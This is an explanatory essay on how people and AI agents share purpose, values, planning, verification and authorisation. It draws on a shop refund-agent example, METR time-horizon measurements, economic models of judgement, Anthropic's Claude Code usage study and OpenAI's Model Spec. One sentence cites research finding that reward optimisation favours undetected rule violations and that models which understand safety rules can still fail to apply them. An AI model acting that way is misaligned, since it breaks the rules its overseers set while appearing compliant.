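# Human roles in setting purpose, values and accountability for AI agents that plan and act

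## What AI agents do, and which decisions are left to people

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code, changing a record or sending a message, to reach a goal someone has given it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Delegation means giving the agent a task and some freedom over how to do it. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and by late 2026 the best of them often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many people expect human work to move towards choosing goals, setting standards, checking results and answering for them. Some go further and say that human responsibility grows as agents become more capable.

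Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They define an agent as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments", where the same action can have different results, so nobody can write down every step beforehand. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress how general the instruction can be. Their example is a request to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months.

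### One refund request, from instruction to result

Suppose an online clothes shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. A manager tells it to refund faulty goods if the customer complains within 30 days, to pay up to £200 without asking, and to pass larger claims to staff. Thirty-four days after ordering a £90 coat, a customer writes that the zip has broken.

A chatbot that receives this message only writes a reply. A member of staff still has to find the order, decide whether the claim is valid and send the refund. The agent does all of that. It looks up the order, finds that the coat arrived five days after the customer bought it, asks for a photograph of the zip, instructs the payment system to return £90, books a courier and writes to the customer. If the courier has no slot that week, the agent revises its plan. It also has to decide whether the 30 days run from the order or from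 the delivery, which the manager never considered, and the customer's refund depends on the answer.

Software can take over more or less of this. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels, based on how much the model determines what a program does. At the first level, the model only produces text, such as a summary of the complaint for a clerk. At the second, it chooses between paths set by a programmer, such as the refunds queue and the fraud queue. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, such as the refund function and £90. The shop's agent is at the fourth level, where the model also determines what to do next and when to stop, and people determine only which tools exist. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues list the system alone as being in control.

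### Six functions, and who performs them

The refund task contains six functions, which one clerk might once have performed without noticing the joins.

| Function | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Fixing what the agent is meant to achieve, and how much each possible outcome is worth | Deciding that wrongly refusing an honest customer costs the shop more than wrongly paying £90 |
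| Supplying values | Giving the standards that the agent should respect where its instructions are silent | Resolving doubts about dates in the customer's favour |
| Planning | Choosing the steps | Order record first, then photograph, then payment |
| Execution | Carrying out the steps | Sending the payment and the letter |
| Verification | Checking whether the work is what the principal wanted | Comparing the payment with the order and the policy |
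| Authorisation | The decision, by someone entitled to make it, to act on the work | Allowing £90 to leave the shop's account |

Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, and it applies to the result of all six functions. If the agent pays 400 false claims, somebody at the shop has to explain the loss, whichever function went wrong.

Agents by definition plan and execute, and they also do some of the verification. Programming agents test their own code, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. Agents do worse at work that calls for judgement, meaning deciding what matters in a situation and how much, rather than predicting what will happen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates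 AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

The refund agent releases the £90 with nobody watching, but the manager authorised that payment in advance, along with every other payment under £200 that the agent finds justified. The human decision now covers a class of cases instead of a single case.

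Purpose and values are harder to divide between people and agents. Hadfield and Koh compare the specification of an AI system's objective to a contract between a principal and the person who acts for them, because neither provides for every contingency. In situations the specification does not cover, the agent's behaviour depends on its training, and so partly on its developer's choices. The shop's manager set most of the purpose but only some of the values, and may never learn how the agent counted the 30 days.

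OpenAI divides work between people and unusually capable agents in a similar way. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People may keep these functions because agents do them badly, as with the evaluation designs that METR's staff rejected, in which case people will do less of this work as agents improve. Or the principal may be unwilling to give up a decision however well an agent would make it, and greater capability does not by itself entitle an agent to make that decision, such as how to spend the shop's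 money.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The most widely cited measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of public models at up to about 27 hours on tasks drawn largely from software, doubling about every 3.6 months.

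METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the established method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person *t* hours, the predicted chance of success is

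1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* expresses how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon lies on the same curve at *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so it is always shorter.

A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the human times correspond to what a new hire or freelancer would need, and someone who already knows the project would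 often be quicker.

The exact figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the newest estimate, 27 hours could be 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the human time by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

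Agents do less well on ordinary work than on METR's benchmark. Using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), Udinmwen reports that the company's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The 46% is close to the 50% success rate METR uses, but on tasks roughly a ninth as long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those extrapolated from the benchmark are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam infers the benchmark horizons from a general index of model capability. The direction of the gap is still credible, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks.

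The horizon hardly matters for the refund agent. A refund takes a clerk perhaps ten minutes, and METR would count 10,000 of them as one short task done 10,000 times. The shop needs reliability. An agent that gets 98% of requests right still makes 200 mistakes in 10,000. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) says some tasks are not worth automating below 98% reliability, especially where errors are costly and hard to detect. Nobody can yet estimate a 99% horizon, because doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length.

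### Supervisory control

Staff who watch over the refund agent are doing supervisory control, which means monitoring and correcting an automated process instead of performing it by hand. Older machines created this kind of work. An autopilot holds the course and altitude the pilot sets, while the pilot watches the instruments and takes over if something goes wrong. Machinists once guided a mill's cutting tool by hand, but the operator of a computer-controlled mill loads a program and oversees the cutting. Armstrong and Shah (2026), who studied more than twenty companies for *Humans in the Loop*, see the same shift in customer service, where some staff now oversee a customer's exchange with a bot instead of holding the conversation themselves.

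A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an automated process before it continues or takes effect. The clerk who receives claims above £200 and a colleague who looks through yesterday's smaller refunds both exercise supervisory control, but only the clerk is in the loop.

Unlike an agent, the mill follows a path that somebody fixed in advance, so its operator can compare the cut with the drawing. An agent makes its own plan, and two sensible plans for the same refund may look quite different. The supervisor therefore has to assess both whether the plan suited the case and whether the agent carried it out.

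As AI gets cheaper, such work becomes more valuable if it complements AI and less valuable if AI can replace it. This reasoning underlies the economics of judgement. If agents handle refunds for pennies, the shop will pay less for typing replies and may pay more for a well-made refund policy.

### Three readings of the claim

Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) offer a general version of the claim about human responsibility in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*. They write that the human contribution "does not withdraw as systems learn more; it relocates", mostly to places that the available instruments do not record. In this form, the claim is difficult to confirm or refute. "Responsibility grows" could mean that more is at stake in each human decision, that people spend more of their working time on such decisions, or that people have more actual control over what happens, and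 one of these can increase without the others.

The stakes are higher when a manager words the 30-day rule badly than when a clerk misunderstands it, because the manager's mistake applies everywhere the rule is used, not just to some of the clerk's own cases. If the shop receives 10,000 requests a month and 3% of them depend on when the 30 days begin, one careless sentence affects 300 customers a month.

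Writing that sentence may take a minute, however, so higher stakes don't necessarily mean more working time. METR suggests that human hours might not decrease, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will then take more labour. If each one takes twice as long, the total stays the same. The total could just as easily fall, or rise because the shop finds more work for a cheap agent to do.

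Mitchell and colleagues argue the opposite about control, that people cede more of it as a system becomes more autonomous, and that the risk to people grows. But their scale ranks autonomy, which a principal grants, so a very capable agent can still have little of it. The shop could require a clerk's approval for every payment, however good the agent became. Control shrinks when the principal loosens the limits because the agent has improved. Suppose the manager raises the ceiling from £200 to £2,000 after a good year. Staff would then review fewer claims, and more money would be at risk because larger sums would go out before anyone had looked at them.

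## Purpose: deciding what an agent should do

An agent's purpose is what it should achieve, including how much each possible outcome is worth. If a clothes shop raises its agent's refund limit from £200 to £2,000, the agent can do more without asking, but the new limit doesn't specify what it should achieve. The instruction "Handle the refunds" only names a task, while "Keep honest customers, even if a few dishonest ones get away with it" starts to define a purpose. The agent can act on that purpose once somebody decides how many dishonest claims the shop will pay to avoid refusing one honest claim.

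### Purpose, planning and prediction

Asking for a photograph of the zip before paying is planning. Prediction means estimating what is true or what will happen, such as whether the photograph is genuine. Purpose differs from both. If the manager knew every relevant fact, including what would follow from each choice, there would be nothing left to predict, and planning would become a search for the best route. The manager would still have to decide whether keeping a customer's goodwill matters more than keeping £100.

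Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, built an economic theory on this distinction. They start from the standard account of a decision under uncertainty, in which a decision maker chooses the action *x* with the highest expected payoff:

max over *x* of Σ *u*(*x*, *θ*) · P(*θ* | *s*).

Here *θ* is the state of the world, for example "this claim is fraudulent", and *s* is the evidence. P(*θ* | *s*) is the probability of that state given the evidence, and *u*(*x*, *θ*) is the value of action *x* in that state. Prediction supplies the probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to spend time and effort working out the payoffs *u*, which textbooks usually take as given, and they call that work judgement. A purpose is the result of judgement in this sense.

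In one of their examples, which is close to the refund case, a bank has to approve or refuse a credit card transaction. If the bank knows whether the transaction is legitimate, the choice is obvious. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad it is to refuse a legitimate transaction and how bad it is to approve a fraudulent one, which it can't learn from more data about the transaction.

An example with invented numbers shows how prediction and judgement combine in their model. Suppose the shop can pass an unusual claim to staff, which is always worth 6 to the shop, or let the agent settle it at once, which is worth 10 if settling suits that kind of claim and 0 if it doesn't. Unusual claims come in two equally common kinds, and before anyone has thought about it, each kind has an even chance of being one that settling suits.

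If the agent can tell the two kinds of claim apart but nobody has worked out which ones to settle, settling is worth 5 on average. The claim goes to staff and the shop gets 6, the same as with no prediction. If the manager has thought through both kinds but the agent can't tell them apart, the agent should settle only when settling suits both. The chance of that is one in four, so the shop gets 7 on average. With both prediction and judgement, the agent settles exactly the claims it should and the shop gets 8.

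When judgement takes time, the effect of better prediction on its value depends on how much time it takes. Agrawal and colleagues prove that better prediction raises the value of judgement when judgement is too slow for anyone to think through both kinds of claim in advance, but still quick enough to be worth doing. A manager who knows which kind of claim has arrived can then think about that kind alone. If judgement is very quick, the manager would have thought through both kinds anyway, and better prediction replaces some of that effort. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) found more generally that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgement and lowers the returns to others.

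### What a badly chosen purpose costs

The refund agent makes the bank's kind of decision thousands of times. Suppose every claim is for £100 and the agent estimates the probability *p* that a claim is fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the shop £100. Refusing an honest customer costs it *H*, which covers lost custom, the time spent on the complaint and perhaps a bad review. On average, then, paying costs 100*p* and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*H*. Refusing is right when

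100*p* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(100 + *H*).

If *H* is £400, the agent should refuse only claims that are more than 80% likely to be fraudulent. If *H* is £100, the threshold is 50%. So if the agent estimates that a claim is 65% likely to be fraudulent, it should accept the claim for a shop where *H* is £400 and refuse the same claim for a shop where *H* is £100.

A manager could easily make the mistake of setting the threshold at 50%, because refusing claims that are probably fraudulent sounds sensible. Suppose *H* is really £400 and 5% of claims have a fraud probability of 65%. With a 50% threshold, the agent refuses all of those claims. Paying one would cost £65 on average, while refusing it costs 35% of £400, or £140, so each refusal loses the shop an average of £75. A clerk who handles 100 claims this way would refuse five such claims and lose £375, while an agent that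 handles 10,000 would refuse 500 and lose £37,500.

The agent in this example estimates probabilities correctly. When it reports a 65% chance of fraud, 65% of those claims are fraudulent, so checking its estimates wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake may also be harder to notice than it would be among people, because an agent applies one threshold to everybody. If twenty clerks worked without a written threshold, some would be stricter than others, and a manager who compared their records might start asking what the right standard was.

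The loss grew a hundredfold because the agent handled a hundred times as many claims. Better prediction reduces the loss. If the agent could tell for certain whether each claim was honest, thresholds of 50% and 80% would lead to the same decisions, and the manager's mistake would cost nothing. If better evidence cut the share of doubtful claims from 5% to 1%, the mistake would cost £7,500 over 10,000 claims, a fifth of the earlier figure but still twenty times what it cost over 100 claims. Shops tend to give better agents more work, so the two effects often occur together. Choosing the right purpose matters more if the volume of work grows faster than the share of doubtful claims shrinks.

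The manager also doesn't have to decide separately about every kind of claim. Agrawal and colleagues suggest ordering situations by how often they come up. In the most common ones, such as a broken zip within the 30 days, people have learned what to do and can program it into the system. In the rarest, nobody can predict well enough to improve on a default, and a machine can apply a default too. People's judgement is most useful in between, in situations that the agent can recognise but nobody has thought through, such as the coat that arrived five days after the customer bought it. As prediction improves, the agent can recognise more situations, and more of them call for a person's judgement. Agrawal and colleagues add that firms can also study those judgements and program them in, so that the machine then handles those situations too.

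### Noticing that something is worth doing

So far the manager has only had to value outcomes that someone has already identified. Somebody also has to notice questions that nobody has asked yet. A manager who reads through a month of refunds might realise that most of the broken zips come from one supplier, and that the shop should change supplier instead of getting better at refunds. Even a well-chosen refund threshold would not reveal this.

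Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, distinguish two kinds of judgement. "Opportunity judgement" is recognising that there is something to start or improve, and "payoff judgement" is knowing which action to take in a given situation. They separate both from implementation skill, the ability to carry out the work, which they assume AI tools replace.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker improves a piece of work again and again. Each time, the worker spots a further improvement with probability *γ*, and gains *M* from making it. When the worker fails to spot one, the process stops. The expected value *V* of the whole process therefore satisfies *V* = *γ*(*M* + *V*), which gives

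*V* = *γM*/(1 − *γ*).

A worker with *γ* = 0.5 makes one improvement on average, and a worker with *γ* = 0.9 makes nine. An AI tool that raises the gain from each improvement by £100 is therefore worth an average of £100 to the first worker and £900 to the second. In this model, opportunity judgement always becomes more valuable as tools get better.

Payoff judgement doesn't always become more valuable when people get an AI tool. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a doctor who gets an AI diagnosis. A correct diagnosis is worth more to a doctor who knows which treatment to give, so the tool normally makes the doctor's judgement more valuable. But people who have a tool put in less effort of their own. If the doctor's effort falls so far that the final diagnosis is right less often than before, good judgement about treatment is useful less often and loses value.

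There is little direct evidence on the split between these abilities. Agrawal and colleagues point to a randomised trial by Roldán-Monés (2024), which gave some competitors in a university debating contest an AI tool. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger debaters improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. This fits the idea that AI replaces skill at execution and adds to judgement, although the trial did not measure judgement separately.

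Agrawal and colleagues also infer from the 2025 model that better tools may make full automation less attractive, because such tools raise the value of the flexible judgement that full automation lacks. A system that runs without people needs its judgement fixed beforehand, so it will miss some opportunities that a person would have seen at the time. These small losses compound. If the system spots improvements 10% less reliably under fixed rules, so that *γ* falls from 0.9 to 0.81, the expected number of improvements drops from nine to a little over four.

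That inference relies on the model's assumption that better tools help the person who uses them but leave the automated system's success rate and fixed judgement unchanged. AI agents may not fit this assumption. An agent that revises its plan when the courier has no free slot is already adjusting to events, at least in choosing its steps. If the same technical progress improves both the agent's judgement and the person's tools, the comparison could favour either the person or the agent.

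### Who decides what in Claude Code

The largest body of evidence on how people and agents divide decisions comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts. Claude responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output.

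Anthropic had an AI model read each session, list every meaningful decision, and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. The model sorted the decisions into two kinds. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished, while execution decisions settle details such as the wording of the code, the files it goes into and the commands that Claude runs. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

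The 70% figure is the users' share of planning decisions, which include more than decisions about purpose. Anthropic's planning category covers deciding what to build and what counts as done, which belong to purpose, and choosing an approach, which is planning in the ordinary sense. The measure also counts all decisions equally, so choosing to build a payment system counts the same as choosing to leave a test for later. Claude made about 30% of these decisions. Some of them may have been about what counts as done, and such decisions can shift the purpose without the user noticing. Because the figure is an average over seven months, it doesn't show whether the users' share fell as the models improved.

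Anthropic also had the AI model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them. The rating has little to do with job titles or programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong at month end. Expertise in this sense is close to being good at giving an agent a purpose and knowing enough to judge whether the agent has met it.

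| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| Sessions with at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Sessions in trouble that users abandoned | 19% | 5–7% |

A session counts as a verified success if the AI model rated the user's goal as achieved and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests. The success rates are for sessions matched on kind of work, value, month, subject and broad occupation group. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working grasp of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit. Among sessions that ran into trouble, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts.

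Experts also got more work out of each prompt, with 12 actions and 3,200 words compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Much of that gap reflects differences in the kinds of work experts and novices do. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model family, each step up the expertise scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

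Occupation, which Anthropic could infer in about 70% of sessions, mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The ten largest occupation groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than the software group. Managers may be good at delegating. They may also be more likely to write "yes, that's what I wanted", which counts as evidence of success.

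Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. Anthropic estimated those values by matching sessions to freelance job postings, so they are more useful for comparisons over time than as amounts of money.

The study has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Anthropic used its own AI model to classify how people use its own product, and the same transcripts supplied both the ratings of expertise and the judgements of success. Users whose sessions go smoothly have fewer chances to look confused, which would produce some correlation between rated expertise and success even if expertise made no difference. Anthropic did check parts of the classification against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions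 that its model labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. No such record exists for who made a decision or how expert a user was.

Anthropic could not see what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the code. It also left out sessions in which another program calls Claude Code or a user gives one prompt and walks away, which it describes as a substantial share of total use. The 70% therefore describes only people who stay in conversation with an agent. People probably make the fewest decisions in the excluded sessions, so the figure is likely to overstate how much people steer agents in general.

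### Four thousand problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a test in which people converse far less with the agent. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model produced results on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026).

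People supplied very little during this work, but a great deal before it. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method to determine whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such method exists, and then wanted to know whether one exists for solutions in fractions. One of the model's papers settles that version in 62 pages. Several generations of mathematicians had passed down the question and the reasons for caring about it, so OpenAI only had to decide to ask it.

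Mathematicians also agree on what counts as success, whereas the shop's manager had to work that out for refunds. A proof is either correct or not, and nobody has to decide how much a nearly correct one is worth. Agrawal and colleagues (2018) say that people exercise judgement where nobody can write the objective down as code, but for much of mathematics it can be written that way. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but this leaves a question about purpose. As Leech and colleagues point out, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians had asked.

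Choosing which problems to work on mattered less than it does for a human mathematician, who can attempt only a few in a career. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. At that price, OpenAI could try 4,000 problems. Cheap execution replaced some of the judgement needed to pick promising ones, which is a counterexample to the rule that opportunity judgement always becomes more valuable as tools improve. The 2025 model assumes that a person has to spot each opportunity before the tool is useful, but mathematics already had a long list of problems to try.

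People had to use their judgement again once the results existed. For the special cases, somebody had to decide that a partial answer to the original question was worth publishing. OpenAI also had to decide how to release hundreds of papers at once, and it consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. Outsiders can't fully trace how much people at OpenAI directed the work itself, because the company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

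OpenAI still supplied the purpose for each problem, because it wanted the question answered and chose to have the model work on it. But mathematicians had already posed the question, and passing it on to a model can take very little work. If "people set the purpose" means only that somebody picked a known question, the claim is true here but tells us little about how much people contributed.

Agents may soon not need a person even to choose the question. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's results include apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. With such a ranking, an agent told only to "make progress in mathematics" could choose its own problems. The person who gave that instruction would have decided little more than that mathematics was worth the money.

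### The objection that agents acquire judgement too

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, object to the bicycle model by name. A bicycle needs a rider, but they argue that agents that plan, act and learn "increasingly internalize the very judgment capacities these models reserve for humans". In their view, machines can take over any task that people can reduce to a metric, however prestigious it was or however much training it required. They also suggest that much of what people call intuition may be the brain's way of processing data that nobody has yet learned to compress.

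The 2019 theory has no defence against this, since Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only people can exercise judgement. They gave a reason, which was that apart from some simple experiments in closed settings, no AI could work out the payoffs that people have in their heads. In the refund example an agent can come close. It only has to watch the staff. If they pay claims with a 75% chance of fraud and refuse claims with an 85% chance, their threshold *p*\* lies somewhere between. Turning the earlier formula round gives

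*H* = 100*p*\*/(1 − *p*\*),

so the staff are behaving as if wrongly refusing an honest customer costs between £300 and about £570. With more claims the agent could narrow the range. It could also skip the staff and estimate *H* from sales records, by comparing what customers spend after a refusal with what similar customers spend after a refund. If the shop cares only about profit, *H* was a prediction problem all along, and the manager's judgement was a rough substitute for data that nobody had collected.

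Agents can therefore learn a good part of what Agrawal and colleagues classed as judgement, and that part will probably grow. It is less clear how much they have learned so far. Catalini and colleagues offer a theory of where the economy is heading and do not test how well agents judge, while the evaluation designs that METR's researchers rejected suggest that agents are still weak where no metric exists. Catalini and colleagues still recommend that firms arrange work as a "sandwich", in which people set the intent, machines execute, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. They expect verification to be the scarcest part, because human time limits it.

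But if agents can learn judgement, it isn't obvious why intent should stay with people. Catalini and colleagues mostly describe intent as where the value of human work will end up. A better reason is that learning what somebody wants is different from being entitled to decide it. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, separates four functions that discussions of AI often run together: predicting what is likely, evaluating something against a criterion, judging which grounds matter, and authorising an organisation to act on them. Hill argues that one of these can get cheaper without the others doing so. Evaluating a million refund claims for pennies doesn't give an agent the right to decide how generous the shop will be.

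The difference shows when the agent and the manager disagree. Suppose the agent has studied three years of decisions and predicts that the manager will value a wrongly refused customer at £400. The manager says £600, because the shop wants to be known for generosity. The agent's prediction was wrong. The manager's decision might turn out badly for the shop, but it can't be wrong in that way, because it sets the shop's policy. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't give the agent the right to decide, just as being able to predict a spouse's vote doesn't give someone the right to cast it.

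Entitlement doesn't guarantee that anybody exercises judgement, though. A policy can authorise a whole class of actions in advance, as Hill notes, and then no person decides when the agent acts. Agrawal and colleagues showed in 2018 that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them. A busy manager might let the agent propose *H* and approve the figure at a glance. The manager would still have set the purpose, in the sense that they had the right to change the number and didn't. But if the agent infers the figure from past decisions, it will repeat the mistakes in them. If last year's staff refused every claim that looked more likely false than true, the agent will infer that *H* is £100 and go on losing £75 on each of those doubtful claims.

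## Values: the standards an agent follows where instructions run out

Suppose the manager of the clothes shop has worked out exactly how bad it is to refuse an honest customer. The refund agent still has to decide whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, whether to mention that the shop would also repair the zip, and how to answer a customer whose coat was a present for someone who has since died. The manager's instructions cover none of this, so the agent has to rely on its values, many of which come from people the manager has never met.

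### Why no instruction covers every case

Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contingent contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) presents it as the ideal way to align an AI system with human goals. Real contracts are incomplete, partly because there are too many possible situations to list. If ten yes-or-no facts can affect a refund, they combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty combine in more than a million. The writer would also have to anticipate every relevant fact. Some terms would be useless because neither party could check whether the other had kept them.

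*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory of incomplete contracts to AI. A designer gives an AI system a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, but the scores differ from the values of the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. A reward function is worse than a contract in one respect. When a contract omits a situation, the parties can sort it out, but a reward function scores every action, including actions its designer never imagined.

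Contracts between people work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps using law, custom and conscience. A manager who tells a new clerk to keep refund costs down doesn't need to add that the clerk mustn't throw away customers' letters. Colleagues would object, and most clerks would be ashamed to do it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can connect an incomplete contract to these outside standards the way people do.

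An agent has to fill the gaps in its instructions with what it learned in training. It has read far more law and etiquette than any clerk, but it may not act on what it has read. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) points out that a language model can show a good understanding of safety rules when asked about them and still fail to apply them during a task.

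### What the developer, the deploying company and the user may decide

The developer trains the model. The deploying company, here the shop, gives it standing instructions for a particular application, and the user makes requests. (OpenAI calls the deploying company the "developer".) If customers write to the refund agent directly, they are its users, so the user and the shop may want opposite things.

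OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, including what each party may decide. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences. Honesty and transparency cover what the model knows, what it does and how sure it is. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to everyone affected and respect for social and professional norms.

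These values often conflict, and the principles that spell them out differ in how easily other people can change them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

| Strength of the principle | Who can change it | Possible example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, by revising the Spec | Not giving one customer another's home address |
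| User level | The user, by saying so explicitly | Controlling and reporting side effects, such as a refund that also cancels a loyalty card |
| Guideline | The user or deploying company, even by implication | Writing in a neutral tone |

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, OpenAI's come first, then the deploying company's, then the user's. The shop can therefore require a photograph before every payment, and a customer can't persuade the agent to skip it. Most of the rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also holds itself to "red-line" principles on human safety and human rights, which appeared in its *Model Spec* (2025) and which it has left unchanged.

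Faithfulness to intent allows a model to look past the literal words of a request, within limits. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user dictates an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not act as if they had already changed their mind just because it predicts they will. Similarly, if an agent predicts that the manager will value a refused customer at £400 and the manager says £600, the agent has to accept £600.

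### Rules and the model's own judgement

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, relies less on rules. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgement, and it tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to find the best action where those rules would fail. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote the constitution, which is about 20,000 words long, with contributions from several Claude models. Anthropic uses it directly in training, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*.

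Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference by cutting back principles such as "love humanity" and "be curious". The two companies have moved closer in another respect. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

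Both companies want their models to exercise judgement, but they differ on what should guide it. Anthropic hopes the model itself will have "genuine care and ethical motivation". OpenAI wants the model's judgement to serve other people's intentions, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue on their own.

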